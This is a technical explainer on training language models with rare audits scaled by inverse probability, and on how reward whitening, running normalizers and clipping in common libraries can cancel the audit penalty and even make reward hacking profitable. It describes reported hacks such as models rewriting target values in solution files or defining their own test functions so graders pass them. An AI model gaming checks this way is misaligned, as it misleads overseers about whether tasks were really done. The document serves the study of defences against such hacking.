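# Reward whitening and running normalization when rare audited rewards are scaled by inverse probability

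## Audited rewards, inverse-probability scaling and why rewards are normalized

Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving each output a number, the reward, and making highly rewarded outputs more likely. For language models, the rewards often come from fast automatic checks, which a model can learn to pass without doing the task. Some training schemes therefore send a small random share of outputs to a slower, trusted check and multiply the result by one over that share, so that the average matches what checking every output would give. Much reinforcement learning code also divides rewards by an estimate of their standard deviation to keep the size of updates steady. The two practices interfere because multiplying a penalty by a hundred also inflates the estimated standard deviation, and dividing by that estimate can then shrink the average penalty that the multiplication was meant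 to preserve.

### The policy, the reward and the update

The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution π(y | x) over possible outputs y given a prompt x. The model's parameters determine these probabilities. The *reward* is a number assigned to an output, and training aims to raise the average reward of outputs sampled from the policy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a setup in which an automatic verifier runs tests on an output or compares it with a known solution, and the reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the output and 0 if it rejects it.

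A *policy-gradient update* changes the parameters after each batch of sampled outputs. For every output there is a direction in parameter space that raises its probability fastest, the gradient of log π(y | x). The update adds up these directions over the batch, each with its own weight:

update direction = Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The weight Aᵢ is the *advantage* of output i. In its simplest form, it is the output's reward minus the average reward of the outputs it competes with, Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Subtracting the mean without dividing by anything is called *centering*. It makes only differences in reward matter, so adding 5 to every reward in the batch doesn't change the update. Which outputs share a mean depends on the algorithm. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which several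 of the experiments on audited training use, samples a group of outputs for each prompt and compares each output with its own group.

### Proxy rewards and audits

The easily computed reward that every output receives is the *proxy reward*, and a *hack* is an output that earns it but fails the trusted check. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on two tasks with well-known hacks. In an arithmetic puzzle that the model solves in code, it rewrites the target value in its own solution file so that the test passes. In programming problems, it defines its own test function, which the grader then runs. Moya and colleagues built a small task to show how far a proxy reward can diverge from the intended task. The model replaces a string of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checks only the last two digits, and each prompt contains a hint that is correct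 only in those two. After the model was trained on that reward alone, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Moya and colleagues had seeded the starting model with hacks, so the figure is weak evidence of how often hacking arises unprompted.

More data from the same verifier does not help. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record has the same distribution whether every accepted output is correct or some are hacks, so no monitor that reads only this record can distinguish the two cases. An *audit*, which is an expensive, trusted check of one output, supplies the missing information. The training code chooses at random which outputs to audit, so it knows exactly what share of them is audited. This share is the *audit rate*, p.

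In Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment, so rare audits can be enough if the punishment is severe enough. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to an AI model whose answers an auditor may check. The margin in favour of good behaviour is the audit probability times the gap between reward and punishment, minus the gain from misbehaving. Halving the probability and doubling the gap leaves the first term unchanged. The paper uses "incentive" operationally, to mean a training signal that makes a behaviour more or less probable, which is all the argument requires.

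### The scaled reward

*Inverse-probability scaling* turns this trade into a formula. Let w be the proxy reward of an output, g the value that an audit would assign to it, and m a marker that is 1 if the output is audited and 0 if not. The reward that goes into training is

r = w + m(g − w)/p

An output keeps its proxy reward w unless it is audited. If it is audited, the training code adds (g − w)/p to w, where g is the audited value and p is the probability of an audit. When g equals w, the audit doesn't change the reward.

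For a given output w and g are fixed, and only m is random, with mean p. Hence

E[r | output] = w + p(g − w)/p = g

and averaging over outputs gives E[r] = E[g]. The scaled reward is *unbiased*: its expected value is the one that full auditing would have given.

Inverse-probability scaling comes from survey statistics. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, used it to estimate population totals from samples whose members had unequal chances of selection. *Get the Most out of Your Sample* (2011) gives the estimator for a single value v, which is v/p if the value is sampled, where p is its probability of selection, and 0 otherwise. The scaled reward applies this estimator to the correction g − w and adds the result to the proxy reward w. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) uses the same construction, with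 an arbitrary baseline in place of w, to estimate the quality of a service from a few audited cases. Its proof requires the baseline to be fixed before the draw that decides on the audit. A proxy reward meets this condition, but a quantity computed after the audits have come in may not.

The proof also assumes that every output that might be a hack has some chance of being audited, and that audits are correct. Moya and colleagues note that their version of the argument does not cover outputs with zero audit probability or audits with systematic errors. The audit rate can vary between outputs, as long as each correction uses that output's rate.

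Unbiased rewards give unbiased updates as long as every step between them is linear. Centering is linear, since a mean is a sum divided by a constant. Li and colleagues prove that, for GRPO with centered advantages, independent random audits with inverse-probability scaling give the same expected policy gradient as auditing every output that passed the initial check. This result covers only the raw gradient. Adaptive optimizers and gradient clipping are nonlinear, so the resulting parameter step may not match the full-audit step on average.

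### How fast the spread grows

Being right on average has a price in variance. The total variance of r is the variance of its conditional mean plus the mean of its conditional variance. The conditional mean is g. Given the output, m has variance p(1 − p) and the multiplier on it is (g − w)/p, so the conditional variance is p(1 − p)(g − w)²/p², which simplifies to ((1 − p)/p)(g − w)². Therefore

Var(r) = Var(g) + ((1 − p)/p) E[(g − w)²]

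The first term is the variance of the rewards under full auditing. The second comes from choosing audits at random, and it vanishes when p = 1. *Get the Most out of Your Sample* gives v²(1/p − 1) for the variance of the bare estimator. The second term has the same form, with g − w in place of v.

When p is small, the second term dominates and the standard deviation is close to the square root of E[(g − w)²]/p, so it grows as 1/√p. A *spike*, meaning a penalty enlarged by inverse-probability scaling, equals w + (g − w)/p and grows as 1/p. Cutting the audit rate by a factor of 100 makes the spike about 100 times larger but the standard deviation only about 10 times larger. A caught hack therefore lies further out in the tail of the reward distribution as audits become rarer.

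Published training runs have used moderate audit rates. In their arithmetic puzzle, Li and colleagues randomly audit 28% of the outputs that pass. The proxy reward is 1.2 and the target value for a hack is −0.8, so a caught hack receives 1.2 − 2/0.28, or −5.94. When an audit takes hours of expert time, rates of one in a hundred or lower become attractive, and these produce larger reward spikes.

### What normalization is for

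A *normalizer* is any step that divides rewards by an estimated *scale*, which is the standard deviation or a substitute for it. It may also subtract a mean. Some normalizers estimate the scale from the current batch, and others use statistics accumulated over earlier batches.

The simplest reason to divide rewards by their standard deviation is to control the size of the gradient step. Rewards multiply the update, so scaling every reward by ten has the same effect on a plain gradient step as scaling the learning rate by ten. Reward units are largely a matter of convention. In the two tasks of Li and colleagues, the gap between passing and failing the simple check is 1 in the puzzle and 3 in the programming problems, so a learning rate tuned on one would be off by a factor of three on the other. Dividing by the standard deviation puts both sets of rewards in comparable units, so one learning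 rate may work for both.

Many algorithms also train a *critic*, a network that predicts future reward and supplies the average from which advantages are computed. A critic learns by regression, and its errors have the same units as the rewards and are squared in the loss. In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) measured loss scales across 57 Atari games. The scales differ by up to ten orders of magnitude between games, and they drift during training as the policy improves or finds new sources of reward. The paper lists heavy tuning, instability, slow learning and interference between objectives that share a network as consequences. The agents in the study learn value functions, so the evidence bears most directly on critics. The argument about step size is arithmetic and does not depend on this evidence.

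In the same paper, Schaul and colleagues list dividing rewards by their standard deviation among the "false friends", because it ignores any constant offset in the rewards and the discounting of future ones. They prefer to scale the critic's errors. They also warn that when a reward is much larger than any before it, the scale must be updated to include it before the learner takes a step, or the step may be enormous. This is sound advice for game scores. An audited reward, however, is made large deliberately because its size keeps the average correct, so shrinking it in proportion to its size works against the audit.

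### A batch with ten hacks

Consider a batch of 100 outputs, 10 of them hacks and 90 honest. For simplicity, all the honest outputs fail the task. A hack has a proxy reward of 1 and an audited value of −1, and an honest output has 0 for both. The audit rate is p = 0.01, so there is one audit per batch on average.

A hack gets a reward of −1 because a reward of 0, the same as for an honest failure, would leave every output in the batch with an advantage of zero under full auditing. Training would then push neither toward hacking nor away from it. Li and colleagues recommend setting the hack reward to twice the failure reward minus the pass reward, which here is 2 × 0 − 1 = −1.

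A caught hack then receives 1 + (−1 − 1)/0.01 = −199. An uncaught hack keeps its reward of 1, and an honest output gets 0 with or without an audit. The average reward of a hack is 0.01 × (−199) + 0.99 × 1 = −1, as the proof requires. Agarwal and colleagues' margin is also 1 in favour of honesty, because the expected penalty is 0.01 × 200 = 2 and the gain from hacking is 1.

For the variance, g is −1 for a tenth of the outputs and 0 for the rest, so Var(g) = 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09. The squared correction is 4 for a tenth of the outputs, so E[(g − w)²] = 0.4. The variance is 0.09 + 99 × 0.4 = 39.7, nearly all of it from the lottery, and the scale is 6.30. The expected number of scaled penalties in a batch, *spikes per batch*, is 100 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.1. Here is the same batch at other audit rates:

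| Audit rate p | Reward of a caught hack | Scale | Size of that reward in units of the scale | Spikes per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.1 | −19 | 1.92 | 9.9 | 1 |
| 0.01 | −199 | 6.30 | 31.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | −1,999 | 19.99 | 100 | 0.01 |

The proxy reward is wrong about every hack, but keeping it in the formula reduces noise once the policy produces enough correct solutions. Training on audits alone, with r = mg/p, is also unbiased, and in this batch it would be less noisy: a caught hack would receive −100 and the variance would be about 10. But if 50 of the 90 honest outputs were correct solutions worth 1 under both checks, the variance from random auditing would be 59.4 without the proxy reward and still 39.6 with it, because an audit that confirms the proxy reward adds no noise.

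With the proxy reward alone, the batch mean is 0.1, so a hack has an advantage of +0.9 and an honest output −0.1, and training reinforces hacking. With scaled audits, the mean reward is −0.1 on average, so a hack has an average advantage of −0.9 and an honest output +0.1. Scaled audits therefore exactly reverse the average advantages while checking only 1% of outputs.

Unbiased training discourages hacking on average, but only because of a few unusual batches. The chance that no audit lands on any of the ten hacks is 0.99¹⁰, about 90%. In such a batch every hack keeps its advantage of +0.9, and the ten advantages add up to +9. In a batch with one caught hack they add up to −171, which is large enough to outweigh the more common +9 batches.

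Dividing every batch by the true scale, 6.30, would be harmless. A hack's average advantage would shrink from −0.9 to −0.14 but stay negative, and a higher learning rate would make up the difference. But training code has only an estimate of the scale, computed from rewards that in most batches contain no spike and in a few contain a huge one. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training agents that work from very high-resolution images, proves that a step divided by a scale from its own sample is not exactly unbiased in a finite sample, but converges to a positive multiple of the true gradient as the sample grows. A batch of 100 outputs is a very small sample when it contains only 0.1 spikes on average. Li and colleagues find that the match with full auditing fails once GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation. The next question is whether a hack's average advantage at least stays negative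 when the scale is an estimate.

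## How the common normalizers compute their statistics

A normalizer's estimate of the scale depends on which rewards enter it, how quickly older rewards lose weight, and whether the code adds a new reward to its statistics before or after dividing that reward. If the code adds first, a spike contributes to its own divisor, whereas if it divides first, the spike is divided by the old scale and inflates the divisor only for later rewards. Most of the implementations below add first, as Schaul and colleagues recommend.

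### Batch whitening

The code that OpenAI published with its 2019 work on training language models from human preferences uses batch whitening of rewards. ICLR Blogposts' *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* documents a reimplementation whose learning curves nearly match those of OpenAI's code. The code trains with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy, and assigns a reward to each token (a word or piece of a word). Every token's reward includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, called the KL penalty, and the last token's reward also includes the score of the whole response. In a three-token response with a score of 0.4, the first two rewards are penalties only and the third is a penalty plus 0.4.

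The rewards of all the tokens in a minibatch, the slice of a batch that one gradient step uses, go into this function:

```
whiten(values, shift_mean):
    mean     = average of values
    variance = average of (values - mean)^2
    out      = (values - mean) / sqrt(variance + 0.00000001)
    if shift_mean is false:
        out = out + mean
    return out
```

The function stores nothing between calls. It computes the mean and scale from the current rewards and applies both to those same rewards, so a spike always affects its own divisor. The small constant prevents division by zero when all the values are equal.

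In the code, `shift_mean=False` restores the mean, although the prose in the ICLR Blogposts article says `shift_mean=True` does. OpenAI's code calls the function with the flag set to false for rewards, and later with it set to true for advantages, whose mean it removes.

The mean that comes back is the raw one, not divided by the scale. With μ for the mean and σ for the scale, each reward r becomes

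r′ = r/σ + μ(1 − 1/σ)

The second term is the same for every reward in the batch. In the batch of 100 outputs under full auditing, with mean −0.1 and scale 0.3, whitening one reward per output changes a hack's reward from −1 to −3.1 and an honest output's reward from 0 to 0.23. The gap between them grows from 1 to 3.33, a factor of 1/σ, and the mean stays at −0.1.

Outputs differ in length, so the code pads the short ones to a common length. TRL, Hugging Face's library for reinforcement learning on language models, whitens token-level rewards with a function called `masked_whiten`, which uses a mask marking the response tokens to keep padding out of the mean and variance. *ppo norm* (2023), a blog post on normalization in PPO, quotes the call from TRL 0.8.3, which sets `shift_mean=False`, as OpenAI's code does.

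If each of the 100 outputs has 50 tokens, with its reward on the last one and negligible KL penalties, the statistics cover 5,000 values, of which 4,990 are zero. The scale then falls from 0.3 to 0.045, and the gap between a hack and an honest output grows to 22.4. The constant term also becomes a small length bonus of 0.043 per token, so an output gains 0.43 by being ten tokens longer, whether or not it is a hack. If the average reward were positive and the scale still below 1, the term would be negative and would favour short outputs.

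In the one direct test on language models, reward whitening had its clearest effect on length. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's later work on summarizing Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They ran PPO with and without reward whitening, on batches of 512 responses with a single minibatch. With whitening, the models wrote shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5 preferred them to human-written ones less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well.

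The constant term may explain part of this. One response in the paper has a score of 4.5 on its last token. If a typical response had that score on the last of 53 tokens and zeros elsewhere, whitening would add −0.054 to every token, which would reward stopping earlier. The paper does not offer this explanation, which rests on arithmetic from one example.

We can conclude little about audited rewards from the experiment, because its rewards had no spikes. The reward models' scores had standard deviations between 1.4 and 1.9, and every score was within five standard deviations of the mean. At an audit rate of 0.01, a caught hack in the batch of 100 is more than 31 scales out.

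Implementations also differ in how they compute the variance. OpenAI's TensorFlow code divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of values, while PyTorch by default divides by one less. In the ICLR Blogposts article, nine rewards from 1.2 to 2.0 have a variance of 0.067 by the first method and 0.075 by the second. The resulting standard deviations differ by 0.5% for 100 values, but by 7% for a group of eight outputs, a plausible size in GRPO.

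The 2019 code also contains a normalizer with fixed statistics. Before and after training the reward model, it samples responses from the unmodified language model and measures the mean and standard deviation of their scores. It then sets a multiplier and an offset that give these scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and keeps the multiplier the same throughout policy training. Huang and colleagues set only the offset, so that human-written summaries score 0 on average. A spike from an audit would not change the statistics in either variant, since both compute them from the reward model's scores before policy training begins.

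### Cumulative mean and variance

Running normalization carries statistics over from earlier batches. The simplest version gives equal weight to every reward since the start of training. It stores the number of rewards n, their mean, and S, the sum of their squared deviations from the mean. All three start at zero. Welford published a way to update them one value at a time in 1962:

```
for a new value x:
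    n        = n + 1
    d        = x - mean              (the old mean)
    mean     = mean + d / n
    S        = S + d * (x - mean)    (the new mean)
    variance = S / (n - 1), or 1 while n is 1
```

The method gives the same variance as computing it over all past rewards at once, without storing them. Subtracting the squared mean from the mean of the squares would also give this variance in exact arithmetic. But when the mean is large relative to the spread, those two numbers are nearly equal, and rounding errors can be larger than their difference.

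Training code usually receives rewards in batches, and a batch can update the statistics in one step. Let the batch have m values with mean b, and let B be the sum of their squared deviations from b:

```
for a new batch (m, b, B):
    d    = b - mean
    N    = n + m
    S    = S + B + d^2 * n * m / N
    mean = mean + d * m / N
    n    = N
```

The sums S and B measure deviations from different means. The third term in the line for S corrects for this, and it is zero when the means agree. Suppose nine fully audited batches like the one above have been processed, so that n = 900, the mean is −0.1 and S = 81. A tenth batch without any hacks has m = 100, b = 0 and B = 0. The new mean is −0.09 and the new S is 81 + 0.01 × 90 = 81.9, so the variance over all 1,000 rewards is 0.0819. Direct calculation gives the same value, because 90 of the 1,000 rewards are −1 and 0.09 − 0.0081 = 0.0819.

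*Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) uses Welford's update to scale rewards for agents that learn from each step once and then discard it. The code updates the statistics with the new value and then divides. The paper also tests an exponential average that keeps 99.999% of its old value at each step, and reports very similar performance. This suggests that the choice between the two matters little for game and robot-control rewards, but the result may not hold for rewards with rare spikes.

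### Exponential and growing windows

The weight of a new reward in a cumulative average shrinks as training goes on. An exponential moving average keeps it constant. Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022), in *BYOL-Explore*, give a complete recipe. Their agent explores games and simulated 3-D environments, and its reward is the error of its own predictions about what it will see next. These errors change as the predictions improve, so a scale fixed at the start would soon be wrong. The recipe stores a running mean M, a running mean of squares Q and a batch counter c:

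```
start: M = 0, Q = 0, c = 1, a = 0.99
for each batch of rewards:
    M     = a * M + (1 - a) * (batch mean)
    Q     = a * Q + (1 - a) * (batch mean of squares)
    c     = c + 1
    M'    = M / (1 - a^c)
    Q'    = Q / (1 - a^c)
    scale = sqrt(max(Q' - M'^2, 0) + 0.00000001)
    out   = rewards / scale
```

The recipe updates the averages with the current batch before dividing the rewards. It uses the mean to compute the variance but does not subtract the mean from the rewards. Taking the maximum with 0 prevents rounding errors from making the variance negative.

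The division by 1 − a^c is a *bias correction*. Both averages start at zero, so after one batch each holds only 1% of that batch's value. Dividing by 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 would restore the full value. In the recipe as printed, the counter starts at 1 and increases before the correction, so the first division is by 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, and the corrected averages are about half their correct values. For the fully audited batch of 100, the first scale is 0.22 instead of 0.3, which makes the rewards about 37% too large. The error in the averages falls to 9% after 10 batches and 0.6% after 100. Starting the counter at 0 removes it.

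Guo and colleagues describe an optional step that subtracts a running mean from the normalized rewards and sets negative results to zero. The agent then pursues only its largest prediction errors. This suits rewards that are never negative, but it would set every penalty in audited rewards to zero.

A third kind of average has a window that grows with training. Yu, Xu and Zhang (2021), in *TAAC*, use one for agents that learn simulated robot control and driving. They keep the same two averages, M and Q, but the weight of a new reward depends on L, the number of updates so far:

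```
start: L = 0, M = 0, Q = 0
for a reward r:
    h = 8 / (L + 8)
    M = (1 - h) * M + h * r
    Q = (1 - h) * Q + h * r^2
    L = L + 1
to normalize a reward r:
    out = (r - M) / sqrt(Q - M^2), clipped to [-k, k]
```

The first reward gets a weight of 1, so the averages need no bias correction. After L updates, the weight of the reward from update l is roughly proportional to (l/L)⁷, which puts 57% of the total weight on the latest tenth of the updates and nearly all of it on the latest half. This normalizer subtracts the mean, unlike the one in *BYOL-Explore*. The clipping limit k is 1 or 5, depending on which worked better for a standard algorithm on the task.

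Yu and colleagues update the statistics only with rewards sampled from the replay buffer. They do not specify whether they add a sampled reward to the averages before or after normalizing it. They apply the normalizer to ten of their fourteen tasks and omit it from the four walking and running tasks, which they found extremely sensitive to how the reward is defined.

The three kinds of average differ most in how much weight the latest update receives:

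| Updates so far | Cumulative average | Exponential average, decay 0.99 | Growing window, 8/(L + 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.5% | 47% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.6% | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.8% |

The exponential column assumes that bias correction is done correctly. Early in training, the cumulative and exponential averages behave almost alike, while the growing window follows recent rewards much more closely. After about 800 updates, the growing window gives a new reward less weight than the exponential average does. These weights determine how far a single spike moves the scale and how long its effect lasts.

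### Scaling by a discounted return

In tasks with many steps, the critic predicts the *return*, which is the sum of all future rewards, with each later reward multiplied by a further factor γ slightly below 1. The spread of returns can be much larger than the spread of single rewards, so some normalizers divide by the standard deviation of a return instead. The true return depends on rewards that have not yet arrived. These normalizers therefore use a running total of past rewards, the *reward trace*, in which older rewards shrink by γ at each step:

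```
for each step with reward r:
    U   = gamma * U + r
    update the running variance with U
    out = r / sqrt(variance + 0.00000001)
    if the episode has ended: U = 0
```

The code computes the variance of U but divides the reward itself. It updates the statistics before dividing and subtracts no mean. When episodes vary in length, subtracting a constant from every step would change the total reward of longer episodes relative to shorter ones, much as the leftover mean does in batch whitening.

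Elsayed and colleagues, whose reward scaling works this way, prove that the trace and the true return have the same variance if the mean of the rewards and the covariances between them do not depend on the position in the episode. Language-model rewards that arrive only on the last token break this assumption. In the 50-token example with γ = 1, the return equals the final reward at every token, so its standard deviation is 0.3. The trace is zero until the last token, and its standard deviation is 0.045. Dividing by the trace's scale would leave the critic with returns that have a standard deviation of 6.7 instead of 1. If the code treats the whole output as a single step, the trace equals the reward and the method reduces to a cumulative variance of rewards. At an audit rate of 0.01, the scale in the batch of 100 would then settle near 6.30.

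Gymnasium, a library of simulated environments for reinforcement learning, provides this method as a wrapper called `NormalizeReward`. By default, γ is 0.99, the variance is cumulative, and rewards are not clipped. The maintainers warn that the scaling will be wrong if the wrapper is new or the policy has changed recently. Their example shows the effect of a new wrapper. It records the rewards from 100 random actions in a task where a car has to climb a hill, with and without the wrapper, using the same random seeds. The wrapper multiplies the mean reward by 4.8 and the standard deviation by 9.6. A constant divisor would have multiplied both by the same factor, so the divisor must have changed during the 100 steps. The standard deviation with the wrapper is 0.28 rather than 1 because the divisor measures the spread of the trace, not of the rewards themselves.

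The wrapper also treats the end of an episode differently from the pseudocode. On the terminating step, Gymnasium keeps only the last reward in the trace. In environments that reset on the following step, the code does not set the trace to zero, so the last reward carries over into the next episode. A penalty of −199 at the end of a long episode would enter the statistics again as roughly −197, −195 and so on. Single-step episodes avoid this because every step terminates the episode and restarts the trace.

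Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_normalize* contains a similar wrapper, `VecNormalize`. In version 2.2.1, it follows the pseudocode and resets the trace after every episode. Like Gymnasium's wrapper, it has a switch that freezes the statistics, and it uses the same default γ. The main difference is that it clips normalized rewards between −10 and 10 by default.

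This clipping can cancel the effect of scaled audits even when the scale is exactly right. With a scale of 6.30, an uncaught hack in the batch of 100 receives 1/6.30 = 0.16. A caught hack should receive −31.6, but clipping raises this to −10. The average reward for a hack is then 0.99 × 0.16 − 0.01 × 10 = +0.06, while an honest output receives 0, so training would favour hacks. Users can raise the clipping limit enough to preserve the full penalty.

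### What training libraries offer now

The wrappers in Gymnasium and Stable-Baselines3 normalize rewards as they come out of a simulated environment. Libraries for language models normalize them elsewhere. TRL 0.8.3, from an older generation of the software, whitens rewards at the token level.

Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page lists OpenAI's 2019 code and both accounts of PPO's implementation details among its references, but the current overview in the *TRL* documentation marks this trainer as experimental. The overview does not mark the GRPO and RLOO trainers as experimental. RLOO centers each output's reward by comparing it with the average reward of the other outputs for the same prompt. GRPO can also divide by the group's standard deviation, the step that breaks Li and colleagues' match with full auditing. For TRL users, the group statistics in GRPO are therefore now likely to matter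 more than the whitening of PPO rewards.

OpenRLHF, another library for training language models, can normalize rewards on the server that runs its reward model. The documentation's example turns this on by starting the server with `--reward.normalize_enable`. Users can also replace the reward model with their own Python function, which they pass to the trainer. An audit correction computed in that function would not go through the server, so the server would not rescale it. A correction built into the server's output might be rescaled, depending on where in the server the normalization happens.

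In version 0.5 of verl, a third such library, the PPO code applies `masked_whiten` to advantages instead of rewards. It computes each token's advantage from the rewards and the critic's predictions, adds the predictions back to get the returns on which the critic trains, and then whitens the advantages over the response tokens. The returns therefore keep the raw units of the reward, so the critic must learn from targets that include spikes of −199. The policy trains on advantages with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

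Whitening the advantages makes reward normalization partly redundant, because whitened advantages do not change when all the raw advantages are scaled by the same factor. So in a PPO trainer that whitens advantages, dividing the rewards by a common scale affects the policy mainly through the critic and through the constant that whitening adds to each token. Switching off reward whitening in such a trainer does not protect audited rewards, because the code still divides each batch of advantages by a standard deviation that includes any spikes.

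## Batch whitening with no spike, one spike or many

With batch whitening, a hack's average advantage depends on how far one spike raises the scale and on how many batches contain no spike. The figures below use the batch of 100 outputs with ten hacks and an audit rate of 0.01. Each output has one reward until the discussion of tokens. Unless stated otherwise, the standard deviation divides by the number of values, as in OpenAI's code.

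### How one spike inflates the scale

Let a batch contain B − 1 ordinary rewards with mean μ₀ and standard deviation s, and one spike R. The rule for adding a new batch to cumulative statistics also works for adding a single value, and it gives the sum of squared deviations for the whole batch:

(B − 1)s² + (R − μ₀)²(B − 1)/B

Dividing by B − 1 gives the unbiased variance, s² + (R − μ₀)²/B. The ordinary mean μ₀ is tiny beside a spike, so we can drop it and take the square root:

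σ ≈ s √(1 + R²/(B s²))

With s = 0.30, R = −199 and B = 100, the formula gives a scale of 19.9. Direct calculation gives 19.8, or 19.9 with the unbiased divisor. Without a spike the scale is 0.30, so a single caught hack raises it by a factor of 66.

The term R²/(B s²) is the size of the spike relative to the ordinary rewards. It reaches 1 when |R| = s√B, which is 3 here. At an audit rate of one half, a caught hack would get a reward of −3, and one such reward would raise the scale by about 41%. When |R| is much larger than 3, the ordinary rewards hardly affect the scale, which is close to |R|/√B, so doubling the penalty roughly doubles the scale.

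For the other 99 outputs, the spike acts like a sudden cut in the learning rate. The raw reward gap between an uncaught hack and an honest output is 1. Whitening turns it into 3.33 in a batch without a spike and 0.05 in a batch with one.

### The cap on a whitened reward

If the scale grows in proportion to the spike, the whitened spike stops growing. There is an exact limit. Write eᵢ for the deviation of reward i from the batch mean. The deviations sum to zero, so eᵢ is minus the sum of all the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of B − 1 numbers is at most B − 1 times the sum of their squares:

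eᵢ² = (Σⱼ≠ᵢ eⱼ)² ≤ (B − 1) Σⱼ≠ᵢ eⱼ²

With the population standard deviation, all the squared deviations add up to Bσ², so the sum on the right is Bσ² − eᵢ². Collecting the eᵢ² terms gives B eᵢ² ≤ (B − 1)Bσ², and therefore

|eᵢ|/σ ≤ √(B − 1)

With the unbiased standard deviation, the squared deviations add up to (B − 1)σ² instead, and the same steps give |eᵢ|/σ ≤ (B − 1)/√B. Equality holds when all the other rewards are identical. Li and colleagues prove the unbiased version for GRPO groups, and the same argument holds for a batch.

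At B = 100 the two limits are 9.95 and 9.9. Whitening turns the spike of −199 into −9.949. At an audit rate of 0.001, a caught hack's reward is −1,999, which whitens to −9.950. The extra 1,800 points of penalty change the whitened reward by about 0.001.

After whitening, an uncaught hack in a batch without a spike gains 3.0, and a caught hack loses 9.95. Whitening reduces the penalty from 199 times the gain to about 3.3 times, while hacks still escape the audit 99 times out of 100.

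The cap on the size of a normalized advantage is lower in small groups, at 2.47 for a GRPO group of eight and 3.75 for a group of sixteen. Li and colleagues work through a group of eight with four hacks and four failures at their audit rate of 28%, where a caught hack's reward is only −5.94. If the audit catches one hack, that hack has a normalized advantage of −2.42. The three uncaught hacks have the highest advantage, at +0.59 each, and the four failures have +0.17 each.

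### How the average changes sign

With k of the ten hacks caught, the hacks' rewards add up to 10 − 200k. The batch mean is a hundredth of that, so the hacks' average centered advantage is 0.9 − 18k. The variance of the rewards is 0.09 + 396.4k − 4k². Whitening divides the centered advantage by the square root of this variance:

| Caught hacks in the batch | Probability | Scale | Hacks' average advantage, centering | Hacks' average advantage, whitening |
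|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.904 | 0.30 | +0.9 | +3.0 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 19.8 | −17.1 | −0.86 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 27.9 | −35.1 | −1.26 |
| Average over all batches | | | −0.9 | +2.6 |

About one batch in 9,000 has three or more caught hacks, and these batches add almost nothing to the average advantages. With centering alone, a hack's average advantage is −0.9, but whitening the same rewards raises it to +2.6. Whitened advantages sum to zero within a batch, so an honest output gets −0.29 on average. Training on the whitened rewards would teach the model to hack, even though the original rewards are correct on average.

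Whitening also gives every batch the same total weight, because the squared whitened advantages always add up to B. With centering alone, the squared advantages add up to 9 in a batch without a spike and 39,249 in a batch with one, so the one batch in ten with a spike can outweigh the rest. With whitening, the outcome depends mostly on how often batches push in each direction, and nine in ten push toward hacking.

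A larger penalty cannot fix this. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the whitened advantages of h hacks in a batch of B outputs sum to at most √(h(B − h)) in absolute value, which is 30 here. Li and colleagues use the same kind of bound for a group. A batch without a spike already reaches +30, since its ten hacks get 3.0 each. No penalty could push the sum in the other batches below −30, so the average stays positive as long as more than half of the batches contain no caught hack. With one caught hack, the sum is only −8.6, and even an infinite penalty would only bring it to about −9.0, because the nine uncaught hacks stay slightly above the mean.

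The example has no correct solutions, which makes hacks stand out in batches without a spike. Suppose instead that 50 of the 90 honest outputs are correct solutions worth 1 under both checks. An uncaught hack then gets the same reward as a correct solution, which whitening turns into +0.82 in a batch without a spike. A hack's average advantage over all batches is +0.65, where centering would give −1.4, so whitening still reverses the sign, though the effect is milder than in the original example.

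### Does whitening leave the gradient unbiased?

HAEPO is a training method that weights whole sequences of actions by their returns. In *HAEPO*, Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) recommend batch whitening with the mean subtracted, or z-scoring, for longer tasks because it "leaves the expectation unchanged so the gradient remains unbiased". Taken literally, the claim about the expectation is wrong, because z-scored returns always average zero. A more useful reading is that the expected update keeps its direction, but the example contradicts that too, because the expected advantage is −0.9 before the division and +2.6 after it.

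The reason is a covariance. Let N be the hacks' average centered advantage in a batch and σ̂ the estimated scale. Then

E[N/σ̂] = E[N] · E[1/σ̂] + Cov(N, 1/σ̂)

In the example, E[N] is −0.9 and E[1/σ̂] is 3.02, so their product is −2.72. The covariance is +5.35, because N is positive in exactly the batches where σ̂ is small. The two terms add up to +2.63. If σ̂ were the same in every batch, the covariance would be zero and dividing by σ̂ would only rescale E[N] by a positive factor.

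*ResT* (2025), a paper on training models to use tools, proves this for a constant scale. If rewards are standardized with their true mean and standard deviation under the current policy, the expected gradient is exactly the true gradient divided by the standard deviation. The paper adds that with batch statistics, each output's term depends on the whole batch. *PAIR* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026), a paper on choosing which partly written answers a model should finish, proves that its correction is unbiased for centered rewards. That proof also excludes random standardization, because the numerator and the denominator depend on the same rewards.

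Subtracting the batch mean does not cause this problem. Because the mean includes each output's own reward, subtracting it multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/B, without changing the gradient's direction. Nomand and colleagues derive this factor for groups. In a batch of 100, the expected gradient shrinks by 1%.

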